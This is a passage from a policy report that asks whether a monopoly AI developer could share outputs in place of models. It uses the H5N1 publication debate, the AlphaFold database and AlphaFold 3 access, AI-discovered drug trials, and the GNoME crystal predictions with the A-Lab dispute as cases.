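In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. One reason was the lack of a system for restricted access. The researchers had also clarified their findings, and the majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They expected the data to help with surveillance. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information, which could damage cooperation against pandemics.

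The minority had read the same revised paper and thought it would directly enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a dangerous strain early enough for the data to help much. So the two sides disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper removed the hardest step, and about how soon defenders could use it. Working through the five questions would have identified these disagreements but not settled them.

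The Congressional Research Service's neutral report, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, explains that anyone making the modified virus would need further knowledge and skill even if they had the methods. But it also notes that published methods can let people repeat an experiment they couldn't have devised.

Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper further. The full studies came out in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The restricted system still did not exist that November, when NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) described the choice as either open communication or severe restriction, such as classifying the work as secret.

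The draft report lists four features that might justify holding back a flu study: the virus it produces could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are weak, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. NSABB adds that one feature can be decisive, and that these assessments ultimately rest on informed but subjective judgement. The list largely overlaps with the questions about harm, the hardest step and defenders. It doesn't separately cover methods that transfer to other targets, or the combined effect of a series of studies.

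Accumulation was already a problem in this case. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the decision had only "kicked the can down the road". In Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, he says the board had heard from Fouchier about a further mutation, which would presumably go into another paper. Each new paper might add only a little to the last one, so a board that reviewed them separately could approve the whole series without ever deciding whether the series as a whole should be published. A monopoly developer would at least have a complete record of its releases and could judge each new output against all of them.

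## The AlphaFold protein database

Hausenloy and colleagues chose AlphaFold as an example of what MAGIC could give the world. Its database is the best-known case of a developer giving away AI results in bulk. Anyone can download more than 200 million predicted protein structures for free, for academic or commercial use. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and runs the database jointly with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a publicly funded research institute in England.

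DeepMind released both the AlphaFold database and the model behind it, so the database can't prove that a developer can keep its model to itself and still give science most of the benefit. The model's successor, AlphaFold 3, is a better test because for six months outsiders could use it only through DeepMind's website.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as which other molecules it can bind to. A protein *structure* describes that shape by giving a position for each atom.

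Biologists can read a protein's *sequence*, the order of its amino acids, cheaply from its gene. Finding its shape by experiment is slow and takes a lot of trial and error, for example to get the protein to form crystals. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) reported almost 220 million known sequences, but experimental structures for just over 55,000 distinct proteins.

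AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence without simulating the physics of folding. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses* (Lytras, Ghafari and Grove, 2026) explains that AlphaFold compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms and looks for positions that change together. If one position tends to gain a positive charge when another gains a negative one, the two probably sit close together in the folded protein. During training on experimental structures, AlphaFold learned to turn such patterns into shapes. Its predictions are usually poor when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

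AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well that small part of the structure would match an experiment. Above 90, the prediction is generally accurate enough for detailed work, such as studying where a drug might bind. Between 70 and 90, the path of the chain is usually right. Predictions that score from 50 to 70 should be used with caution, and a score below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

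A predicted structure can score well throughout and still be wrong as a whole. Many proteins consist of several compact parts joined by flexible links, and AlphaFold may get each part right but put them in the wrong positions relative to each other. The database therefore gives a second measure, the *predicted aligned error*, which estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be if someone lined up the predicted and true structures at another.

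These estimates matter a great deal to anyone who receives only the results. A scientist who has the database but not the model can't rerun a doubtful prediction with different settings, so they have to decide how far to trust the one on file.

### Five years of releases

The first release covered humans and 20 other species, and within a year the database had grown almost 600-fold. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the releases up to 2022. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the next large update, and *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (EMBL-EBI, 2026) covers the latest big expansion.

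| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | More than 360,000 structures from 21 species, including humans, maize and a malaria parasite |
| December 2021 | Most of Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt sequence database that experts have reviewed |
| January 2022 | Proteins of organisms on the World Health Organization's priority lists |
| July 2022 | Most of the remaining UniProt sequences, for a total of over 200 million |
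| November 2022 | Corrections to about 4% of all the structures |
| October 2025 | An update to match UniProt's 2025 sequences, with variant forms of the same protein |
| By February 2026 | Bacterial, parasite and viral structures from outside research groups |
| March 2026 | About 1.7 million *complexes*, in which proteins join together, with 18 million less certain ones available separately |
| October 2026 | Notes on individual amino acids, which an AI system extracts from published papers |

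A numerical bug in the July 2022 release produced bad predictions for more than eight million proteins. These predictions had low confidence scores, which gave careful users some warning. But anyone relying on the database alone had to wait four months for better predictions, until the corrections of November 2022.

The database also fell behind as biologists revised the sequences. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's 20,504 full-length human structures with the UniProt sequences of June 2025 and found that 631 (about 3%) no longer matched. It found similar discrepancies in other species. Bertoni's team acknowledges that the database had fallen several years behind before the 2025 update. The outdated entries were mostly a nuisance, since a researcher with the model could run it on the corrected sequence. States that had given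 up advanced AI in exchange for such a database would need a promise that it would be maintained as well as delivered.

### Why people wanted the database when they could have the model

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, the month the database opened, and let outsiders download the weights. The database's home page, run by Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, still directs users to the code if the database doesn't have the structure they need. Anyone with suitable computers could therefore predict new structures without DeepMind, so DeepMind was never sharing only AlphaFold 2's output.

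In their 2023 paper, Varadi and colleagues ask why a database is necessary when researchers can run the software. One reason is that many biologists aren't used to scientific software. Looking up a structure also takes seconds, while predicting one may take hours of computing, and it would be wasteful for thousands of laboratories to predict the same structures. Other databases also need finished structures that they can build into their own pages. The full collection takes up about 23 tebibytes, which a university could download in two and a half days over a fast connection.

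So outputs can be useful even to people who are free to use the model. A study summarised by ATTRACT, a European research and innovation programme, gives some evidence about who wants the outputs and who wants the model. It matched 659 articles that cited only the database with 659 that cited only the original AlphaFold paper. Those citing the database were more likely to apply protein structures to problems such as drug discovery and the mechanisms of disease, while those citing the paper were more likely to be about algorithms and methods. Citations are a rough guide to use, though, and someone who cites only the database may also have run the model.

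This division of users is encouraging for output-only sharing, because a health ministry mostly wants the applied work and a monopoly developer mostly wants to hold back the methods. But applied researchers could use the open model whenever the database didn't meet their needs, as virologists soon had to.

### The missing viruses

The database left out viral proteins from the beginning. In 2023, Varadi's team listed them among several gaps, along with very short and very long proteins. The team wrote that these limitations were "under discussion" but gave no reason for omitting viral proteins.

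Viruses may have been left out for safety, but that would have been a strange precaution. The first release included proteins from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria, and the January 2022 release deliberately added more disease-causing organisms. The exclusion also covered viruses that infect only plants or bacteria.

There are also technical explanations. Viruses evolve quickly, so AlphaFold often has too few recognisably related proteins to compare. Some viruses also make one very long protein that is later cut into working pieces, and much of the database only includes proteins of up to 1,280 amino acids. None of this establishes DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's reasons.

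Outside groups filled the gap using the open model:

- Nomburg and colleagues' *Birth of protein folds and functions in the virome* (2024) predicted 67,715 structures from 4,463 viral species.
- Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues (2024), in *BFVD*, added 351,242, using ColabFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other scientists had adapted.
- Litvin, Lytras and colleagues (2025), in *Viro3D*, covered 85,162 proteins and protein pieces from human and animal viruses.
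- Odai, Leemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Viral AlphaFold Database of monomers and homodimers reveals conserved protein folds*, predicted about 27,000 representative proteins.

By 2026, Lytras and colleagues had counted eight large collections, most of which had appeared within a year, with about 4.4 million predicted viral protein structures in total.

The predictions varied in quality. Litvin's team found that 63% of the amino acids they modelled with ColabFold had confidence scores above 70. The figure was 87% for proteins with a similar experimental structure in AlphaFold's training data and 56% for those without one. But experiments had covered less than 3.3% of the amino acids in these viruses' proteins, so even predictions of uneven quality were a large gain.

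EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* then announced that the database would accept large collections from outside specialists, and two of the first covered viral proteins. Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the Glasgow group that made Viro3D, dates that collection's inclusion to February 2026, more than four and a half years after the database opened.

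Under output-only sharing, virologists could not have predicted the structures themselves. They would have had to ask the developer, and if it refused or had other priorities, the gap would have remained. A gap could also do harm if the developer misjudged the danger, because the same viral structures help people design vaccines. A monopoly developer would need to give recipients a way to challenge omissions and reasons they could examine.

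### AlphaFold 3 behind a server

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. This time DeepMind published the paper without the code or weights and offered a free website, the AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial research. GGR Newsletter, a student publication, reports that the site initially allowed ten predictions a day. *Virus structure predictions*, on the virology reference site ViralZone, gives a later limit of 20. At ten a day, one researcher would need more than six years to predict as many structures as the first database held for humans alone.

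The server also restricted which small molecules a user could include. Predicting how a possible drug binds to a protein is valuable to a pharmaceutical company, and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 for drug discovery.

The server gave researchers supervised access, which is more generous than sharing only outputs. Even so, more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to *AlphaFold 3 angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN. One biologist quoted in the report complained that scientists could not test or reproduce the paper's claims.

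*Nature*, which had published the paper, defended itself in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). It said that it considers matters such as biosecurity when making decisions about code, and pointed out that the paper included *pseudocode*, a description of the algorithms in a form that computers can't run. The protesters replied that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the program would only approximate AlphaFold 3's performance.

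Scientists saw the months-long delay as a waste of their time, but for a monopoly developer trying to stop a capability from spreading, it would be worryingly short. Guarding the weights loses much of its purpose if the developer publishes enough for others to rebuild the capability in months. The developer would have to withhold the method too, which would make its results even harder for scientists to check.

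Biosecurity was probably not DeepMind's main reason for withholding AlphaFold3's code. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that the company never gave it as the reason. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* report, says the company had described the server as a balance between access for research and its commercial interests.

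After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within half a year. It did so on 11 November 2024, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a post to a users' mailing list. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, by filling in a form and waiting two or three days. Once a university laboratory has the weights, DeepMind can't monitor the laboratory's queries or reliably get the weights back.

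DeepMind's control over structure prediction was limited because other groups had built their own predictors, including RoseTTAFold, OpenFold and Meta's ESMFold. Lytras's team writes that both open and proprietary methods have kept improving, particularly for protein complexes. A treaty might remove most of this competition unless it allowed narrow scientific systems, as MAGIC's treaty would.

Isomorphic Labs now holds back more than DeepMind did in 2024. Its newer system, the Drug Design Engine, is available only to selected partners, according to Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). During a new outbreak, a special unit would work with governments and non-profit organisations, using the engine to design diagnostics and treatments. This arrangement is close to a commissioned output. The announcement describes the unit as ready to do this work but reports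 no treatments from it yet.

### Who benefits, and by how much

In March 2026, EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reported more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries. A few months earlier, Bertoni's team had reported about 4.5 million people using the website, so the two counts presumably measure different things. Neither shows how use divides between rich and poor countries, and the total of 190 counts a country with one user the same as a country with thousands.

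DeepMind and EMBL-EBI set up an online course to teach scientists to use AlphaFold. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 10,000 people had used the course by May 2024, almost a quarter of them in the low- and middle-income countries that neglected tropical and emerging diseases affect most. These figures are a small sign that many scientists need training to make use of free protein structures.

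Two studies have tried to measure what AlphaFold did for research, and they disagree on an important point.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures to compare AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology and with other important new methods from the same period. According to a later summary, *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the study matched similar researchers and laboratories and compared how their work changed over time. Researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more, which was similar to the effect of the other new methods. Papers building on AlphaFold 2 or those methods received 25–30% more citations. The study also found a generally positive association with applied research.

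Google DeepMind (2025), citing the study, says that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. These structures were more often unlike known ones, though those from less explored parts of biology had lower resolution. DeepMind describes the study as an independent assessment, but Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that DeepMind supported it financially.

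The economists Hill and Stein (2026) reached a different result in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They used the sudden release of hundreds of thousands of structures in July 2021 as a natural experiment to study how structural biology changed afterwards. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate.

Both findings could be true. The Innovation Growth Lab studied people who adopted AlphaFold, and laboratories that adopt a new tool early may have been about to produce more anyway. Matching can remove only the differences that appear in the data. Alternatively, adopters may really have gained while others did less, leaving total output about the same. Hill and Stein's result is more useful to a government that wants to know how much science as a whole would speed up.

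Their study does show that AlphaFold changed how scientists work. X-ray crystallography, the most common way to find a protein's structure, produces a pattern of scattered X-rays that scientists have to convert into a shape, and a good first guess at the shape makes this much easier. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of the research, reports that the use of such first guesses rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no similar experimental structure. By the end of the period, more than half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction. The free predictions seem to have most helped laboratories that already had the equipment to use them.

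A structure is also far from being a treatment. The database usually gives one fixed shape, although many proteins move as they work or change shape when they meet another molecule. For most of its existence it included only single proteins, and some proteins can't be predicted well on their own. Human Progress, in another extract from *Nature*, describes viral proteins whose shape scientists could predict correctly only by modelling them in pairs. Arcadia Science (2024), a biology company, found that the database also represents some branches of life much better than others, and that accuracy varies along with this bias. Even with a perfect structure, scientists would still have to find a molecule that binds to the protein, make that molecule safe and test it in people.

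### How dangerous is a protein structure?

A protein structure can't hurt anyone by itself. It describes a protein that already exists in nature, and an attacker would still have to decide what to change, make the altered protein or organism, and get it to work. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold, unlike some biological AI tools, does not design new proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development and concluded that AlphaFold 3 gave no material uplift over other readily available structure predictors.

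The company is judging its own product, but its judgement seems reasonable. A malicious group that couldn't grow a virus would gain little from knowing the 3D structure of one of the virus's proteins, and even for a skilled state laboratory the structure would be one of many inputs.

Defenders can use structures straight away to guide experiments. The best example in Griffin's paper concerns malaria. Researchers at Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the first full-length structure of a protein called Pfs48/45, and then showed where antibodies that block transmission attach to it. Vaccine designers learned from this which part of the parasite to target. A vaccine would still take years, so defenders gain a head start only in research.

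Individual structures reveal little about how AlphaFold works, but 200 million of them are useful training data for other models. This is the only part of the danger test where there is real doubt about whether the database passes. It easily passes the part about harm from the structures themselves.

However, a monopoly developer couldn't simply reuse DeepMind's argument that AlphaFold 3 provides no material uplift. That argument rests on a comparison with similar tools that others had already released, and under a monopoly there might be few such tools.

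DeepMind also tested screening on the AlphaFold Server, starting with a block on a small number of viral sequences. Screening lets DeepMind refuse particular requests to the server, whereas anything it withholds from the database must be left out in advance for everyone. A blanket omission like the one for viruses is a serious loss for honest users.

### If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold 2

If DeepMind had published the database in 2021 but kept the model private, biologists would still have received over 200 million predicted structures with confidence scores. Most people looking up a common human or mouse protein would have noticed no difference, and crystallographers could still have used the predictions as first guesses. Much of the measured benefit might have remained, although no study has cleanly separated the benefit of the database from that of the open model.

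Virologists would have lost the most. Researchers studying protein complexes would have had to wait for the 2026 release, whereas the open code let them predict their own. Anyone working on an unusual mutation, a newly discovered organism or an artificial protein would have had to ask DeepMind for a prediction. Outsiders could have compared DeepMind's predictions with new experiments, but they couldn't have run the model on test cases they chose.

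The database would also have kept depending on the people it served. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists around the world spent decades determining and publishing, and it needs their sequences to make predictions. States that supply the data for a monopoly's discoveries could reasonably argue that the results are already partly theirs and that they deserve something more for giving up advanced AI.

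Still, protein structures suit output-only sharing unusually well. Biologists had already compiled an enormous list of sequences and wanted the structure of each one, so DeepMind could predict most of the structures they needed before anyone asked. One company was willing to bear the cost, and the results were fairly safe to publish. A government that wants a drug for a particular disease, or a cheaper material for its own factories, can't rely on finding it among results that someone has already produced.

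## Drug candidates and new materials

A biologist can use a predicted protein structure as soon as it has downloaded. An AI system may propose a new drug molecule or crystal in seconds, but someone still has to make it, test it and turn it into a product, which can take more than ten years. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a cure for cancer among the things MAGIC might share with its members, but at first the members would have only a molecule that might be a cure.

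### From a disease to a medicine

Drug researchers usually begin with a *target*, a protein or other molecule in the body that they think drives the disease. Then they look for a substance that changes what the target does. Chemists make and test many versions, and the one they choose to develop is the *candidate*. Researchers test it in animals to see whether it seems safe enough to give to people, and then in three phases of human trials.

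AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the phases of clinical trials, using figures it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and can last four years. If the results are good, the company applies for approval. It also needs a factory that can make every batch the same.

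*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. *Precision oncology in the age of AI* says that each approved therapy often takes more than a decade and frequently costs over $1 billion.

So far, AI has mainly shortened the beginning of drug development. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. It also says that its chemists make and test 60 to 200 molecules for each project. A monopoly developer would therefore need chemistry laboratories to produce a candidate. If it had only computers, it could only give states lists of untested molecules, which are worth much less.

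### What happens to 100 free candidates

Suppose the monopoly developer gives away 100 candidates that are ready for human trials. The table shows how many would be left after each phase. The middle column uses the tracker's pass rates of 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3. The last column uses a 2024 analysis of drugs from AI companies, in which 80–90% passed phase 1 and 40% passed phase 2, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). There is no phase 3 rate for AI-discovered drugs yet, so the column assumes the usual one.

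| Stage | Left at the usual rates | Left at the early AI rates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After phase 1 | 70 | 80–90 |
| After phase 2 | 23 | 32–36 |
| After phase 3 | 6 or 7 | 8–11 |

The usual rates may be too pessimistic. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report, says that regulators approve around 12% of drug candidates. At that rate, 12 of the 100 candidates would become medicines, which would require about half of the 23 that pass phase 2 to succeed in phase 3. So perhaps 6 to 12 of the 100 would reach patients.

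The early success rates for AI-developed drugs look better mostly because of phase 1. This makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but no better than people at predicting which ones will treat a disease. The evidence on phase 2 is unclear. City News Service describes the 40% as comparable to the rate for ordinary drugs, while PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports 45% for AI companies against 29% for the whole industry, again from limited data. Ren Feng, a co-chief executive of Insilico, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials. His statement is probably credible, since he has a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

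The trials would be expensive. Real costs vary enormously between diseases, but suppose a phase 1 trial costs $5 million, a phase 2 trial $25 million and a phase 3 trial $150 million. Then 100 phase 1 trials, 70 phase 2 trials and 23 phase 3 trials would cost $5.7 billion, or about $475 million to $950 million for each medicine that reached patients. Published estimates tend to be higher, partly because they often include earlier research and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

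A drug company normally pays for clinical trials and recovers the money by charging high prices while a patent keeps competitors out. If the developer gives a drug candidate to everyone, any company can sell the same pill without having paid for the trials, so no company has much reason to pay for them. A free candidate could therefore be less likely to become a medicine than one that somebody owns. Governments could fix this by funding the trials together, or by promising a few years of exclusive sales to whoever completes them, but then taxpayers or patients would pay most of the cost of the donated medicine.

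Buyers also pay little upfront for untested candidates. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that several AI partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion included upfront payments of only 2% of that amount. The rest depends on several drugs succeeding in trials and selling well. By contrast, Takeda paid $4 billion upfront in 2022 for a single psoriasis drug, zasocitinib, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. That drug had already done well in phase 2.

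### The best clinical results so far

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is probably the clearest example of a medicine that came from AI. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically live only a few years after diagnosis. Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and a second program generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper on the drug's discovery, reports that getting from the target to a candidate took roughly 18 months. A phase 1 trial then tested the drug on 78 healthy people.

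The phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

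This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml, give or take about 130 ml, so the drug may have had no effect on lung function.

Serious adverse events were also more common in the 60 mg group, with seven among 18 patients compared with three among 17 on placebo. That could be chance too. But *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account by PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, says there were "no serious safety issues". It also reports better quality-of-life scores, although the researchers called those data largely inconclusive.

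A proper test began in September 2026, when doctors gave the first doses in a phase 3 trial. The trial is due to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and run until the end of 2029. That is more than three years, longer than the time AI saved in finding the candidate. Better drug design wouldn't shorten the 52 weeks, because doctors want to see how patients' lungs are doing after a year.

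Zasocitinib has much stronger results but a weaker claim to be an AI drug. Takeda reports that in two phase 3 psoriasis trials, with a combined 1,801 patients in 21 countries, 71% and 69% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The figures were 11% and 13% on placebo, and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in a separate trial, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a newer rival. The FDA should decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

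These are the company's own figures, but they come from large randomised trials that included competing drugs. It is less clear how much AI contributed. According to the tracker, Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether the drug should count as AI-discovered. An account of the Nimbus research on Extrapolations also emphasises the physics. This matters to a state deciding whether to join a monopoly, because chemists with good software found a successful drug without the kind of AI a treaty would restrict.

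As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to the tracker. Some AI-discovered drugs have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Bilodeau says it did not get beyond an early trial. Insilico had nominated 31 drug candidates by July 2026. Regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials, and one had reached phase 3.

A monopoly developer's AI would presumably be much better than the systems behind these drugs. It might choose better targets, which would help most in phase 2, where two-thirds of the remaining candidates usually fail. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said at BioShanghai Week that scientists have good computer models for atoms, electrons and proteins, but not for patients. If the developer's AI provided a good model of patients, the figures in the table above would need to be revised.

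Some companies claim to have begun doing this. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, simulates trials on virtual patients, and gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before anyone knew the results. KSL says the company got five of the first six right, though coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time. If such predictions prove reliable, the developer could avoid offering candidates that would fail, and states would save most of the money in the example above.

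### Who could use a free candidate

The United States, China, Japan and the larger European countries have drug companies, research hospitals and experienced regulators, so they could take a candidate all the way to patients. India makes large quantities of cheap medicines and could manufacture almost any pill once someone had shown that it worked. Many middle-income countries have hospitals that can take part in trials, but would struggle to pay for a whole trial programme. The poorest countries would have to wait for others to turn the candidates into medicines.

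Once one state has shown that a drug is safe and effective, states that waited can use the same evidence and pay only to make the drug. That cost is usually small for a simple chemical, but much larger for medicines made in living cells. However, every state would rather another paid for the trials, and the few that can afford them would choose diseases that matter to their own patients. Psoriasis is a good commercial prospect, since Takeda forecasts that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib could bring in $3 billion to $6 billion a year at its peak. A candidate for a parasitic disease that affects poor farmers might sit untested in the public collection for decades.

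The same gift would be worth billions to a few states and almost nothing to others, at least for many years. The states that would gain most already have other ways of getting new drugs, and they include those most able to build advanced AI themselves. The others could never have built it, so their promise not to is worth less to the developer.

### If the developer ships finished medicines

The monopoly developer could solve much of this by running the trials itself and giving states medicines instead of candidates. A country with no drug industry could then treat patients once its regulator had approved a drug and its clinics had received it. The developer could also choose which diseases to work on by how many people they harm, since it wouldn't need to recover its costs from sales.

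But the developer would become one of the world's largest drug companies as well as its only advanced AI laboratory. It would need trial sites in many countries, factories or contracts with their owners, and staff to monitor side effects for years afterwards. KSL says the industry spends around $140 billion a year on human trials. Even a tenth of that would be an enormous budget for an international body, and its members would have to fund it.

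Finished medicines would also arrive late. States would stop their own AI development when the treaty took effect, but a drug the developer began designing that day might not reach patients for ten years. A government facing an election in four years may not care much about this benefit. The developer could offer something sooner by finishing the trials of promising candidates that companies had abandoned for lack of money, though this work hardly requires advanced AI.

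### GNoME's 384,870 crystals

Most new materials don't go through anything like the three phases of drug trials, so it is harder to tell how many predictions lead to anything useful. In November 2023, for example, Google DeepMind released a large set of predictions of new crystals from its system, GNoME. Crystals are solids whose atoms form a repeating pattern, and they include most metals, ceramics and salts, as well as many battery materials.

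GNoME looked for crystals that are *stable*, meaning that their atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. An AI model estimated the energy of each proposed crystal, and the researchers checked the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard physics calculation. DeepMind reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals in an existing database. About 380,000 of these remained stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with each other. DeepMind published these for anyone to use.

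The system could go somewhat beyond its training data. According to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), it had learned from crystals with up to four elements and found some with five or six, which chemists have had trouble discovering.

DeepMind's paper described the result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined that claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They proposed that a useful prediction should meet three conditions: someone could make the compound (*credibility*), it is more than a trivial variation on a known one (*novelty*), and there is some evidence that it would be useful (*utility*). They found scant evidence of compounds that met all three.

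One problem is that many of the predictions put similar atoms in separate, orderly places. For example, GNoME predicted a compound in which terbium and samarium, two metals that behave almost identically in a crystal, each have their own positions. In a furnace the two would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variation on a crystal that chemists already knew. The physics calculation gets this wrong because it treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where random mixing has no advantage.

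Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the 384,870 crystals at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. This sample is too small to rule out tens of thousands of new structures on its own. Even if a quarter of the collection had entirely new structures, ten random picks would include none of them about 6% of the time.

Their evidence from the whole collection is stronger. Crystals can be sorted by symmetry, and artificial ordering tends to lower it. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's collection make up about 34% of the entries, and all four lack a kind of symmetry that most known crystals have. Only one of the 24 most common types in the main database of known crystals lacks it, and that type makes up about 1% of structures. Such a large difference would be very surprising if GNoME's predictions fairly represented what chemists could make.

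Many other entries are impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the collection.

Cheetham and Seshadri said that nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the 384,870 compounds, so they would not call them materials. The few uses that DeepMind's paper suggested were in batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri expected most of those compounds to break down at a battery's voltage. They thought the underlying method was sound and that the collection must contain some real surprises, though they hadn't found one.

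In DeepMind's defense, slides by Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's creators, report that scientists had already made 736 of the structures. That is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be credible, but a state gains little from a list of materials that laboratories have already made. The slides also mention a group that used GNoME's stability predictions to guide experiments and made new chlorides. This use seems more promising, because the group treated the collection as a source of data about which reactions might work rather than as a catalogue of finished discoveries.

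By September 2024, AI had not discovered any new material ready for use, according to Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024). Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's materials team, said there that AI might be better at improving materials people already use. If he is right, a public database would be a less effective way to share AI's work on materials. To improve a company's steel or battery, an AI system needs information about what the company makes, with what equipment and at what price, so a state would have to commission the work and reveal some industrial secrets to the developer.

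### The A-Lab dispute

A second *Nature* paper, published alongside GNoME's, described the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the results with little human help. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on GNoME, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, which seemed to show that robots could quickly turn predictions into real substances.

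Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the published data and argued in 2024 that none of the 41 was new. They thought the automatic analysis had misidentified many of the products. Often the robots had apparently made a known compound with its atoms mixed at random, whereas the prediction had them in order. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that they found the same problem in GNoME's collection. This is worrying for anyone hoping to automate the whole path, because the prediction and the check were wrong in the same direction.

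Making compounds is slow compared with predicting them. Even if all 41 had been new, one such laboratory working at that rate would need more than 400 years to make GNoME's 384,870 stable crystals. People would still have to test whether any of the resulting powders was strong, cheap, safe or good at conducting electricity.

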